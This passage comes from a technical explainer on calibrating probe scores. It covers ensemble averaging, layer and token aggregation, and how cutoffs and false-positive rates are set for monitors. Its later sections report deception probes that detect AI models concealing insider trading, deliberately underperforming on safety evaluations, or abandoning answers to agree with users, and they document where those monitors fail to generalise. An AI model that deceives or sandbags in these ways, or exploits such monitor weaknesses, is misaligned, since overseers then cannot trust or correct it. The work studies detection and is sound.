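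Wu and Gales reach a similar conclusion from their inequality. If average confidence equals accuracy for every member and for the combination, the combination can't be more accurate than the members are on average. People usually combine classifiers to improve accuracy. If the combination is more accurate than the members are on average, and each member's average confidence equals its accuracy, the combination must be underconfident.

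### The order of averaging and correcting

In 2020 many researchers believed that averaging several neural networks improved calibration. Rahaman and Thiery (2020), in *Uncertainty Quantification and Deep Ensembles*, showed that this depended on the networks being overconfident to begin with. They trained separate networks on CIFAR-100, a collection of small images in a hundred classes, and averaged the outputs:

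| | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Single networks, uncorrected | 70.8% | 0.098 |
| Average of uncorrected networks | 78.4% | 0.059 |
| Single networks, each temperature-scaled | 70.8% | 0.021 |
| Average of temperature-scaled networks | 78.4% | 0.132 |
| Average of uncorrected networks, then temperature-scaled | 78.4% | 0.034 |

Averaging partly cancelled the overconfidence of the uncorrected networks, but it made the corrected ones underconfident. Before averaging, the corrected networks' average confidence was within 2.1 percentage points of their accuracy, so it was at most about 73%. Averaging can't raise that confidence, but it raised accuracy to 78.4%, so the gap between the two must be more than 5 percentage points.

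Adding more networks increased ECE on another image dataset, from 0.073 for one network to 0.124 for four and 0.139 for fifteen. These networks were trained on only 1,000 images, with a method that already made single networks underconfident. With temperature scaling after averaging, ECE was about 0.03 for every ensemble size tested.

Sometimes the errors happen to cancel almost completely, but a developer can't know this without labels. For one type of network on CIFAR-100, Wu and Gales measured an ECE of 0.016 for the uncorrected average, and correcting it made no real difference.

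Probes at different layers of the same model probably disagree less than separately trained networks do, because their inputs are related hidden states. Averaging their probabilities should therefore cause less underconfidence. Since many individual probes are overconfident, the average could be either overconfident or underconfident.

### Adding logits treats every layer as new evidence

Adding the logits has the opposite weakness. Suppose two calibrated probes both output 0.8, and half of all cases are positive. An output of 0.8 means odds of 4 to 1. If the probes' scores are independent among the positives and also among the negatives, their odds multiply under Bayes' rule to give 16 to 1, or a probability of 0.94. Adding the logits gives the same result, because a logit is the logarithm of the odds.

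But if the second probe only repeats the first, it adds no evidence, and the combined probability should still be 0.8. Averaging the logits gives 0.8 in both cases, so it is underconfident when the probes provide independent evidence.

With more layers, the two answers differ more. If six layers all output 0.8, adding the logits gives 0.9998. If the six were copies of the same probe, with an error rate of one in five, the combined score would imply an error rate of about one in 4,000.

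Even for independent layers, simple addition is right only when the classes are balanced. Each calibrated logit already includes the base rate, so adding L of them counts it L times. The corrected sum is

z = z₁ + z₂ + … + z_L − (L − 1) × log(π / (1 − π))

where π is the base rate. If 1% of cases are positive, two independent scores of 0.8 give odds of 4 × 4 × 99, or a probability of 0.9994. That looks too high, but raising the probability of a rare event from 1% to 80% takes very strong evidence, and here it has arrived twice.

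In real transformers, different layers carry partly overlapping information. Each layer adds to the hidden state it receives, so neighbouring layers have much in common. Their probes can still make different errors, partly because training on a limited sample leaves different estimation errors in each probe's weights.

Platt scaling, fitted on labeled data to the average logit across L layers, can estimate how much the layers overlap. If each layer is calibrated, the fitted multiplier A should be about 1 when the layers are copies of each other and about L when they are independent. Overconfidence also lowers A, so a low value doesn't by itself show that the layers overlap.

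Averaging or adding logits also gives more influence to probes with large weights. A saturated probe with a logit of 14 outweighs nine others at −1.4 each, although its large logit may only reflect memorized training labels. In an average of ten probabilities, no probe can move the result by more than 0.1.

### Correcting the combined score

Whichever rule a developer picks, they have to recalibrate the combined score, using labels for that score. Rahaman and Thiery's results show that correcting each layer first isn't enough. In the example with scores of 0.25 and 0.75, the right correction maps averages of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 to 0, 0.5 and 1. This lowers the Brier score from 0.156 to 0.125, compared with 0.188 for either score alone.

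The maximum needs correction even more, because its average is usually above the base rate. Averaging the probabilities of balanced layers gives a balanced result, but the maximum is at least as high as any single layer's p. In the same example, the maximum averages 0.625, while half the cases are positive. Adding layers can raise the maximum but never lower it. A related rule uses the most confident layer for each case, which tends to favour the most overconfident probe.

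Correcting a combined score can't recover information that was lost when the layer scores were combined. For example, layer scores of 0.9 and 0.5 have the same average as 0.5 and 0.9, even if the first layer is much more reliable than the second. Stacking, which trains a second classifier on all the layer scores, can learn these differences in reliability. For 32 layers, the second classifier has to fit 33 parameters (one weight per layer and an intercept), and it needs scores for cases that the layer probes weren't trained on.

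Charpentier and Fernandes Machado compared averaging and stacking on a dataset of German credit applicants, using a logistic regression and a random forest (an average of many decision trees). Both combinations had a log loss of 0.52, but the estimated squared miscalibration was 0.006 for stacking and 0.013 for averaging.

Recalibrating both combinations with a flexible increasing curve, fitted on separate labelled data, then raised the log loss of the average from 0.52 to 0.75 and that of the stacked scores to 0.63. The Brier scores barely changed, which suggests that the curve moved the scores of a few cases too close to 0 or 1, where errors increase log loss sharply. Comparing log loss before and after recalibration on a further set of labelled data would reveal this problem.

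### EAGLE and two kinds of multi-layer probe

Xiao, Dou and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Uncertainty Estimation in LLMs with Expectation of Aggregated Internal Belief*, combine layers without training any probes. Their method, EAGLE, has a language model answer a question and then asks it to rate, from 0 to 9, how likely the answer is to be correct. It computes a confidence score in three steps:

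1. Take the hidden state from which the model would produce the rating, at each of the last k layers, and apply the model's output step to each one. This gives every layer a logit for each digit.
2. Average the logits over the layers and convert the ten averages into probabilities that add up to 1.
3. Compute the expected rating, which is the sum of each digit times its probability.

If the digits 9, 8 and 2 have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the expected rating is 8.0. Dividing by 9 converts this to 0.89 on a scale from 0 to 1.

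Xiao and colleagues report both ECE and AUROC. They also tested variants of the method, with these results for Llama3 8B on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions:

| Layers | What is averaged | Final score | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last only | – | most probable digit | 0.279 |
| Last only | – | expected rating | 0.188 |
| Last k | probabilities | most probable digit | 0.231 |
| Last k | probabilities | expected rating | 0.635 |
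| Last k | logits | most probable digit | 0.283 |
| Last k | logits | expected rating | 0.017 |

They conclude that averaging probabilities loses information, but an ECE of 0.635 is suspiciously bad. If the probabilities cover only the ten digits, averaging them across layers gives the average of the layers' expected ratings, which can't be extreme unless the layers' own ratings are. More likely, this variant used probabilities over the model's whole vocabulary. Earlier layers would then give most of the probability to other tokens, and the expected rating would be close to zero. The ECE would be close to the model's accuracy, which was 71% in a related test on TriviaQA. This would also explain why the variant that used the most probable digit did about as well as the others, since the ranking of the digits doesn't depend on how much probability the other tokens get. The comparison is therefore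 weak evidence about whether to average logits or probabilities in general.

EAGLE also discriminates weakly, despite its low ECE. Its AUROC on TriviaQA was 0.615 for the same model. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, its ECE was 0.004 and its AUROC was 0.551, so the scores matched accuracy well but barely separated right answers from wrong ones. The other methods tested had similar or lower AUROCs in most cases, so EAGLE was still usually the better choice.

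The method isn't always well calibrated either. Its expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.221 for Qwen2.5 7B on TriviaQA. Asking Llama3 8B to explain its rating before giving it raised ECE from 0.017 to 0.136. Xiao and colleagues tuned the method on labelled questions from the same datasets. The number of layers may act partly like a fitted temperature, because layers with flatter logits pull the average towards the middle of the scale.

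Another approach combines the hidden states before computing any score. *Cross-Layer Attention Probing for Fine-Grained Hallucination Detection* (Suresh, Aljundi and colleagues, 2025) describes a probe that takes the hidden states of all layers at the last token of a response. The probe compresses each hidden state to 128 numbers and passes them through a small transformer, which learns how much weight to give each layer. The output is a single probability that the response is a hallucination, meaning factually wrong.

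They compared this probe with four ways of using separate linear probes: the last layer, the layer with the best validation results, the most confident layer for each case, and a majority vote. The tests covered twenty pairs of datasets, each with training and test data from different domains. These are the cross-layer probe's average percentage gains in AUROC:

| Model | Over last layer | Over best layer | Over most confident layer | Over majority vote |
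|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 7B | 4.9 | 2.1 | 4.9 | 1.7 |
| Alpaca 7B | 0.9 | 1.4 | 1.1 | 1.3 |
| Vicuna 7B | 5.1 | 1.3 | −1.8 | 5.2 |
| Gemma 2B | 6.3 | 3.6 | 1.4 | 3.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.4 | −1.6 | −2.2 | 5.9 |

Using the most confident layer's score was the best of the simple rules on average, and it beat the cross-layer probe on two of the five models. The comparison uses AUROC, which doesn't measure calibration.

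Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, use a simpler combination to detect lies by language models. They fit a linear probe at each of six layers, spread from 30% to 90% of the model's depth. After the text they want to check, they append a question such as "Did you respond truthfully?" and score two possible answers: the one a liar would give ("Yes") and the one that would admit the lie ("No"). The combined score is

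s = average over layers of [σ(z(denial)) − σ(z(admission))]

where z is the logit of a layer's probe. If the probes average 0.7 on the denial and 0.2 on the admission, the score is 0.5. The subtraction is meant to remove any bias that a particular text adds to both scores.

The score s combines differences between probabilities, but it runs from −1 to 1, so it isn't itself a probability. A score of 0.5 doesn't mean a 50% chance of a lie. Hollinsworth and colleagues evaluate detection with AUROC and with the share of positives caught at a fixed false-alarm rate, neither of which requires probabilities. A logistic regression with s as its only feature could convert the score to a probability.

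### Choosing a layer on the test data

Using a single layer avoids the problems of combining scores, but choosing that layer by its test accuracy can inflate the reported result. Suppose a developer fits probes at 32 layers, tests them all on the same 200 cases, and reports the best accuracy. Even if every probe has a true accuracy of 75%, the measured accuracies vary by chance with a standard deviation of √(0.75 × 0.25 / 200) ≈ 0.031, or 3.1 percentage points. The highest of 32 independent normal values is on average 2.07 standard deviations above the mean, so the best layer would appear to be about 81% accurate.

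In practice, the probes share test cases and many errors. If their measured accuracies have a correlation of 0.75, the expected inflation falls from 0.06 to 0.03. It also shrinks with more test data, to about 0.01 with 2,000 cases.

Calibration also gets worse if the developer fits Platt scaling on the same labels used to pick the layer. The correction then matches the confidence to an accuracy of about 78% instead of the true 75%, so the probe will be overconfident by roughly 0.03 on new cases. Measurements on the old cases won't show this. Choosing the layer with the lowest ECE similarly makes the reported ECE too low.

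The usual remedy is to split the labelled data into three parts, one for training the probes, one for choosing the layer and one for the final test. Suresh and colleagues chose their best layer on validation data from the training domain. Hollinsworth and colleagues used only the training loss, keeping a layer if its loss was below 0.6, and all six layers passed. On their balanced data, a constant guess of 0.5 has a loss of 0.69, so the rule excludes only layers where the probe learns almost nothing. With a small dataset, averaging over a fixed set of layers may be better than choosing one, because no labels have to be set aside for the choice.

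### Which tokens to average

A probe that scores a whole response also has to combine the hidden states of its tokens. Many probes use only the last token, while others average the hidden states over the entire response. For a linear probe, averaging the hidden states is the same as averaging the logits:

w·(average of h) + b = average of (w·h + b)

Averaging the tokens' probabilities gives a different result, because the sigmoid isn't linear.

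These choices matter most when the evidence is in a small part of the text. Suppose four tokens near the start of a deceptive response have a logit of 5 and all the others have a logit of −1:

| Rule | p if the response has 100 tokens | p if it has 20 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Average the hidden states or logits | 0.32 | 0.55 |
| Average the probabilities | 0.30 | 0.41 |
| Take the highest token | 0.99 | 0.99 |
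| Use the last token | 0.27 | 0.27 |

With averaged logits, the 80 extra tokens change the label from "deceptive" to "honest", although the suspicious part is identical. Taking the maximum avoids this problem, but a longer text is more likely to contain a high score by accident. Using the last token works better in practice than in this example, because its hidden state can carry information from all the tokens before it.

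The rule for combining token scores can also change the ranking of responses. An honest response of 20 tokens, all with a logit of −0.5, has an averaged score of 0.38, higher than the 0.32 of the long deceptive response. If a dataset contains mostly long deceptive responses and short honest ones, averaging all tokens could give an AUROC below 0.5, while taking the maximum of the same token scores would rank the responses correctly. Rewriting all the responses in a standard format can therefore raise AUROC under one token rule and lower it under another. A reported AUROC is hard to interpret or compare with another unless the study specifies which tokens the probe used in training and testing.

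Token averages also need their own recalibration. An average logit of 1 over 100 tokens may be much stronger evidence than the same average over 20, or no stronger, depending on how much the tokens repeat the same evidence. So a recalibration fitted on short responses can be wrong for long ones, even when the probe, the layer and the rule for combining token scores stay the same.

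## Which uses of a score need calibrated probabilities

Fitting a separate correction for every layer, token rule and response length takes a lot of labelled data, and many uses of a score don't need it. A team that reads the 50 highest-scoring responses each day will read the same 50 whether or not the scores are calibrated. But the team does need calibrated scores if it tells its reviewers "this response has a 90% chance of being deceptive", because that claim depends on the number being accurate.

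| Use | What has to be right |
|---|---|
| Review the 50 highest scores | The order of the scores |
| Flag scores that only 1% of harmless cases exceed | The order, and the spread of scores among harmless cases |
| Flag a case when letting it pass would cost more on average | Whether the true rate is above or below one particular value |
| Set aside the 20% of predictions with the lowest confidence | The order of the confidences |
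| State the accuracy of the predictions that remain | The average confidence of those predictions |
| Show p to someone as a probability | Every value of p |

### Ranking cases for review

When staff time fixes the number of cases people can check, only the order of the scores matters. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) recommends AUROC if that number isn't known in advance. AUROC doesn't measure calibration, but this use doesn't require it.

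*Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) describes a system that sends a probe's most uncertain cases to a classifier that uses more compute. Because the probe was imperfectly calibrated, the system selects the cases closest to the median score instead of those closest to 0.5. This selection requires only the scores' ranks, but the system then averages the two classifiers' scores for those cases, which makes sense only if both use roughly the same scale. The median is also a poor guide to uncertainty when positives are rare. If 1% of cases are positive, the median case is almost certainly negative, and the uncertain cases are near the top of the ranking.

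Kramár and colleagues place two cutoffs on the probe's score and send cases that fall between them to a language model. When they sent about 8% of cases, the combination made fewer weighted errors than the probe or the language model alone, though the error bars were wide.

### Apollo's deception probes

A cutoff with a fixed false-positive rate also works without calibration. For example, *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues, Apollo Research, 2025) tested whether probes could detect when the language model Llama-3.3-70B was being deceptive.

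The probes were trained on two datasets, one of simple roleplaying scenarios and one of contrasting instructions. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) explains how training on the second works. A plain factual statement, such as one about blue whales, is inserted as the model's reply to an instruction to pretend to be either honest or deceptive. A logistic regression then predicts from the hidden states which instruction the model received. It ignores the last five tokens so that it can't just learn whether the statement turned out to be true. The score of a new response is an average over its tokens.

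Even if a classifier trained this way were perfectly calibrated, a score of 0.9 would mean only that 90% of replies with that score followed the deceptive instruction, in a dataset where half of all replies did. It would not be the probability that a real response is deceptive.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues didn't need that probability. They ran the probe on ordinary chats unrelated to deception and set the cutoff to flag 1% of them. With 10,000 chats, the cutoff goes just below the hundredth-highest score. Applying any strictly increasing function to the scores would shift the cutoff too, so the probe would flag the same responses.

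At this cutoff, the probe detected 95% to 99% of the deceptive responses in the tests, which included cases of concealing insider trading and deliberately doing badly on safety evaluations. AUROC was between 0.96 and 0.999. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues still call the performance insufficient for a robust defence, partly because the probe sometimes responds to text that is about deception but not itself deceptive.

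### How often a flag is right

A reviewer who receives a flag will want to know how likely the flag is to be right. That probability depends on the base rate as well as the detection rate and the false-positive rate. Suppose 1% of 100,000 responses are deceptive, and a probe flags 95% of the deceptive responses and 1% of the honest ones. It flags 950 deceptive responses and 990 honest ones, so 49% of its flags are right.

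| Share of responses that are deceptive | Deceptive, flagged | Honest, flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9,500 | 900 | 91% |
| 1% | 950 | 990 | 49% |
| 0.1% | 95 | 999 | 9% |

In general, with base rate π, detection rate R and false-positive rate f, the share of correct flags (the precision) is

πR / (πR + (1−π)f)

A precision of 49% may be excellent for human review, since about half the flagged responses would be deceptive, but it is much less attractive if a flag automatically shuts down a user's session. This precision is an average over all flags. Responses just above the cutoff are usually less likely to be deceptive than those far above it, and a reviewer needs calibrated probabilities to know how much less likely.

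### When the harmless cases change

The false-positive rate stays at 1% only if harmless cases in deployment score like those used to set the cutoff. Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, tested this with a probe that detects help with cyberattacks. They set cutoffs to flag at most 1% or 5% of harmless agent sessions in their validation data, then left them unchanged:

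| Harmless cases | Flagged at the 1% cutoff | Flagged at the 5% cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary coding sessions | 0.09% | 0.56% |
| Legitimate security requests | 2.0% | 5.7% |

On test sessions resembling the validation data, the 5% cutoff worked as intended, flagging 5.4%. But the stricter cutoff flagged security requests over 20 times as often as coding sessions. Because flag rates can vary with the subject, Apollo's 1% false positive rate may not hold for honest conversations about fraud or lying. If the rate there were 5%, only 16% of flags would be correct at a base rate of 1%.

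Setting the cutoff also requires enough harmless cases, and *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) calculates the minimum. Suppose the cutoff is the highest score among m independent harmless cases. The probability that more than 5% of all harmless cases score above it is at most 0.95^m, because all m would have to fall outside that top 5%. To be 95% sure that the false-positive rate is no higher than 5%, m must be at least 59. For a rate of 1%, m must be at least 299. One of Gao's datasets had only 23 independent harmless cases, too few to certify even a false-positive rate of 10% with the same confidence.

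Checking a task repeatedly also raises the chance of a false alarm. If a monitor checks a harmless task ten times, with an independent 5% chance of a false alarm each time, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%.

A monitor with a high AUROC can also make a poor alarm. Gao tested monitors that predict whether an AI agent will follow malicious instructions hidden in its data. One had an AUROC of 0.92 on single attempts. Gao then grouped up to ten attempts at the same task into a case and set a cutoff meant to raise false alarms in at most 5% of cases. At that cutoff, the monitor caught none of the 38 cases with an unsafe attempt and raised no false alarms. Other monitors in the same experiment, with cutoffs meant to limit false alarms to 10% of cases, raised them in 19% to 20%. The test was small, but such failures are possible because AUROC counts every pair of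 positive and negative examples equally, while a strict cutoff depends on the few highest-scoring negatives.

### Cutoffs chosen from costs

A fixed false-positive rate takes no account of how bad a miss is. Suppose a false alarm costs F, a miss costs M and correct decisions cost nothing. If a case has probability p of being harmful, flagging it costs (1−p)F on average, because the flag is wrong with probability 1−p. Letting it pass costs pM. Flagging is cheaper when

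(1−p)F < pM

which rearranges to p > F / (F + M). The best cutoff is therefore

t = cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the probability cutoff should be 0.1. The usual cutoff of 0.5 is right only when the two errors are equally bad.

The formula assumes that p is calibrated. The overconfident safety classifier from earlier gave a score of 0.9 to requests that were harmful 70% of the time. If a false alarm costs 4 and a miss costs 1, then t is 0.8, so the company blocks all requests scored 0.9. For every 100 of these requests, blocking them costs 30 × 4 = 120, while letting them pass would cost 70 × 1 = 70.

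Miscalibration affects a decision only when the score and the correct probability fall on opposite sides of the cutoff. If the cutoff is 0.1, a score of 0.99 that should have been 0.9 leads to the same decision.

A developer with labelled data can also skip the formula, try many cutoffs and keep the one with the lowest cost, as Kramár and colleagues did with a weighted sum of error rates. Flores and colleagues point out that this amounts to recalibrating the model, since it finds the raw score at which the actual rate of positives crosses t. The weights should include the base rate, because error rates leave it out. The total cost per case is F(1−π) times the false-positive rate plus Mπ times the miss rate. If 1% of requests are harmful and a miss has ten times the cost of a false alarm, the false-positive rate should get about ten times as much weight as the miss rate.

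A cutoff found this way is valid for only one set of costs. If the costs vary between customers or change over time, the developer has to search the labelled data again. With calibrated probabilities, the developer only has to recalculate t.

This is why Flores and colleagues favour the Brier score when costs are uncertain. If the costs are scaled to add up to 1, with a false alarm costing t and a miss costing 1−t, the formula sets the cutoff at t. A harmful case with score p is missed at every cutoff above p, and integrating 1−t over those cutoffs gives (1−p)²/2. Similarly, a harmless case gives p²/2. The Brier score is therefore twice the average cost over all values of t for someone who applies the formula to the raw scores. In their survey of 2,610 papers from three machine learning conferences in 2024, fewer than 15% used the Brier score, while accuracy or AUROC was the most common measure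 at each conference.

### Leaving out the least confident predictions

A classifier can also abstain, leaving some cases to a human. This involves a trade-off between coverage, the share of cases the system answers, and risk, the error rate on those answers. *Investigating Selective Prediction Approaches Across Several Tasks* (Varshney, Mishra and Baral, 2022) compared ways of choosing which cases to leave out on 17 language datasets, using BERT, now a very old model. None of the alternatives, including methods that trained a second model on labelled data to predict errors, consistently beat using the highest class probability.

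Leaving out the least confident 20% of predictions requires only the order of the confidences, but miscalibration can distort that order. The earlier safety classifier with scores of 0.8 and 0.2 had a confidence of 0.8 for all 200 requests, although its "harmful" labels were right 90% of the time and its "harmless" labels only 70%. A company that could review only half the requests would have to choose them at random, and about 20 of the 100 remaining labels would be wrong. With corrected probabilities, it would review the "harmless" labels, leaving ten errors. Platt scaling can make this correction, but temperature scaling can't, because it never changes the order of the confidences.

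A system needs calibrated probabilities if it answers only when its confidence is at least 0.95, or if its developers promise that the answers it keeps are 95% accurate. Without calibration, the developers have to label a random sample of the kept answers to measure their accuracy.

### Deception probes on other datasets

Calibration and cutoffs are secondary problems if the scores rank examples badly, and several studies from 2026 found that deception probes often do so on new kinds of deception. Natarajan and colleagues trained a probe with Apollo's default instructions on Gemma 2 9B, a smaller model, and tested it on ten deception datasets. Its AUROC ranged from 0.374 to 0.984, with a mean of 0.689. Probes trained and tested on the same dataset reached an AUROC of at least 0.993 on nine of the ten.

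The wording of the instructions explained about 71% of the variation in performance between probes. The best single pair of instructions, chosen on validation data, raised the mean AUROC to only 0.721. Picking the best pair for each dataset raised it to 0.797, but that required the test labels.

Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, trained a probe on Llama-3.1-8B using Apollo's roleplaying data. It had AUROCs of 0.874 and 0.706 on two insider-trading datasets and 0.606 on deliberate underperformance. When they restricted the probe to between 8 and 15 directions in the hidden states, the 0.706 rose to about 0.93 and the 0.606 to about 0.83. They chose those directions using labels from the new datasets, so although the result shows that the hidden states contained the information, it doesn't show that a developer could have found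 it in advance.

The failures aren't limited to small models. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) reports results on Llama-3.3-70B, the model Apollo used. Probes transferred well between most kinds of truth and falsehood, but their AUROC was only about 0.55 when the model gave up its own answer to agree with a user. A probe trained on all the kinds together did well on all of them, but this helps only with kinds of deception that developers have thought to include.

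In *Beyond Liars' Bench* (Moustafa, Feser and Mai, 2026), some probes ranked lies well below honest answers when a model falsely denied having dangerous knowledge, with AUROCs of 0.12 to 0.19. The study also shows that the share of lies caught at a cutoff of 0.5 is little help in judging a probe. On another dataset, one probe caught 76% of lies but had an AUROC of 0.31. With an AUROC that low, it must also have flagged more than half of the honest answers.

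Reversing the scores would help on a dataset where the ranking is backwards, but a developer needs labels to know which datasets those are.

### Do monitors need probabilities?

Many researchers evaluate monitors only by AUROC and the detection rate at a fixed false-positive rate, for good reasons. Nobody knows how often deployed models deceive, and attackers can change the share of harmful requests overnight. Each such change would make a calibrated probability wrong, while the false-positive rate doesn't depend on the base rate. Harmless examples are also plentiful, but confirmed cases of deception are rare, so there are few positives for fitting a correction. For an alarm that sends cases to human reviewers, the detection rate at a realistic cutoff is probably enough, although Gao's results show that AUROC alone isn't.

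The argument for calibrating a score is that people and programs rarely use it only for its original purpose. A programmer may average it with another classifier's output or add up the scores to estimate how many harmful requests got through. A dashboard may display 0.97 as "97% likely to be deceptive". If the probe was calibrated on balanced data but only 1% of real responses are deceptive, correcting for the base rate lowers that 97% to about 25%. A manager who sees 97% instead of 25% could easily make the wrong decision about suspending a user's account.

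A company that can't calibrate its scores should avoid showing them as probabilities. It could show a rank instead, such as "higher than 99.7% of ordinary chats", though some readers will misread this as a 99.7% chance of deception. A more useful option is to show how often reviewers confirmed past flags with similar scores. This is histogram binning, and the labels come from reviews the company already does. Those labels cover only scores above the cutoff, so the company also has to review a random sample of unflagged responses to estimate how much deception the probe misses.
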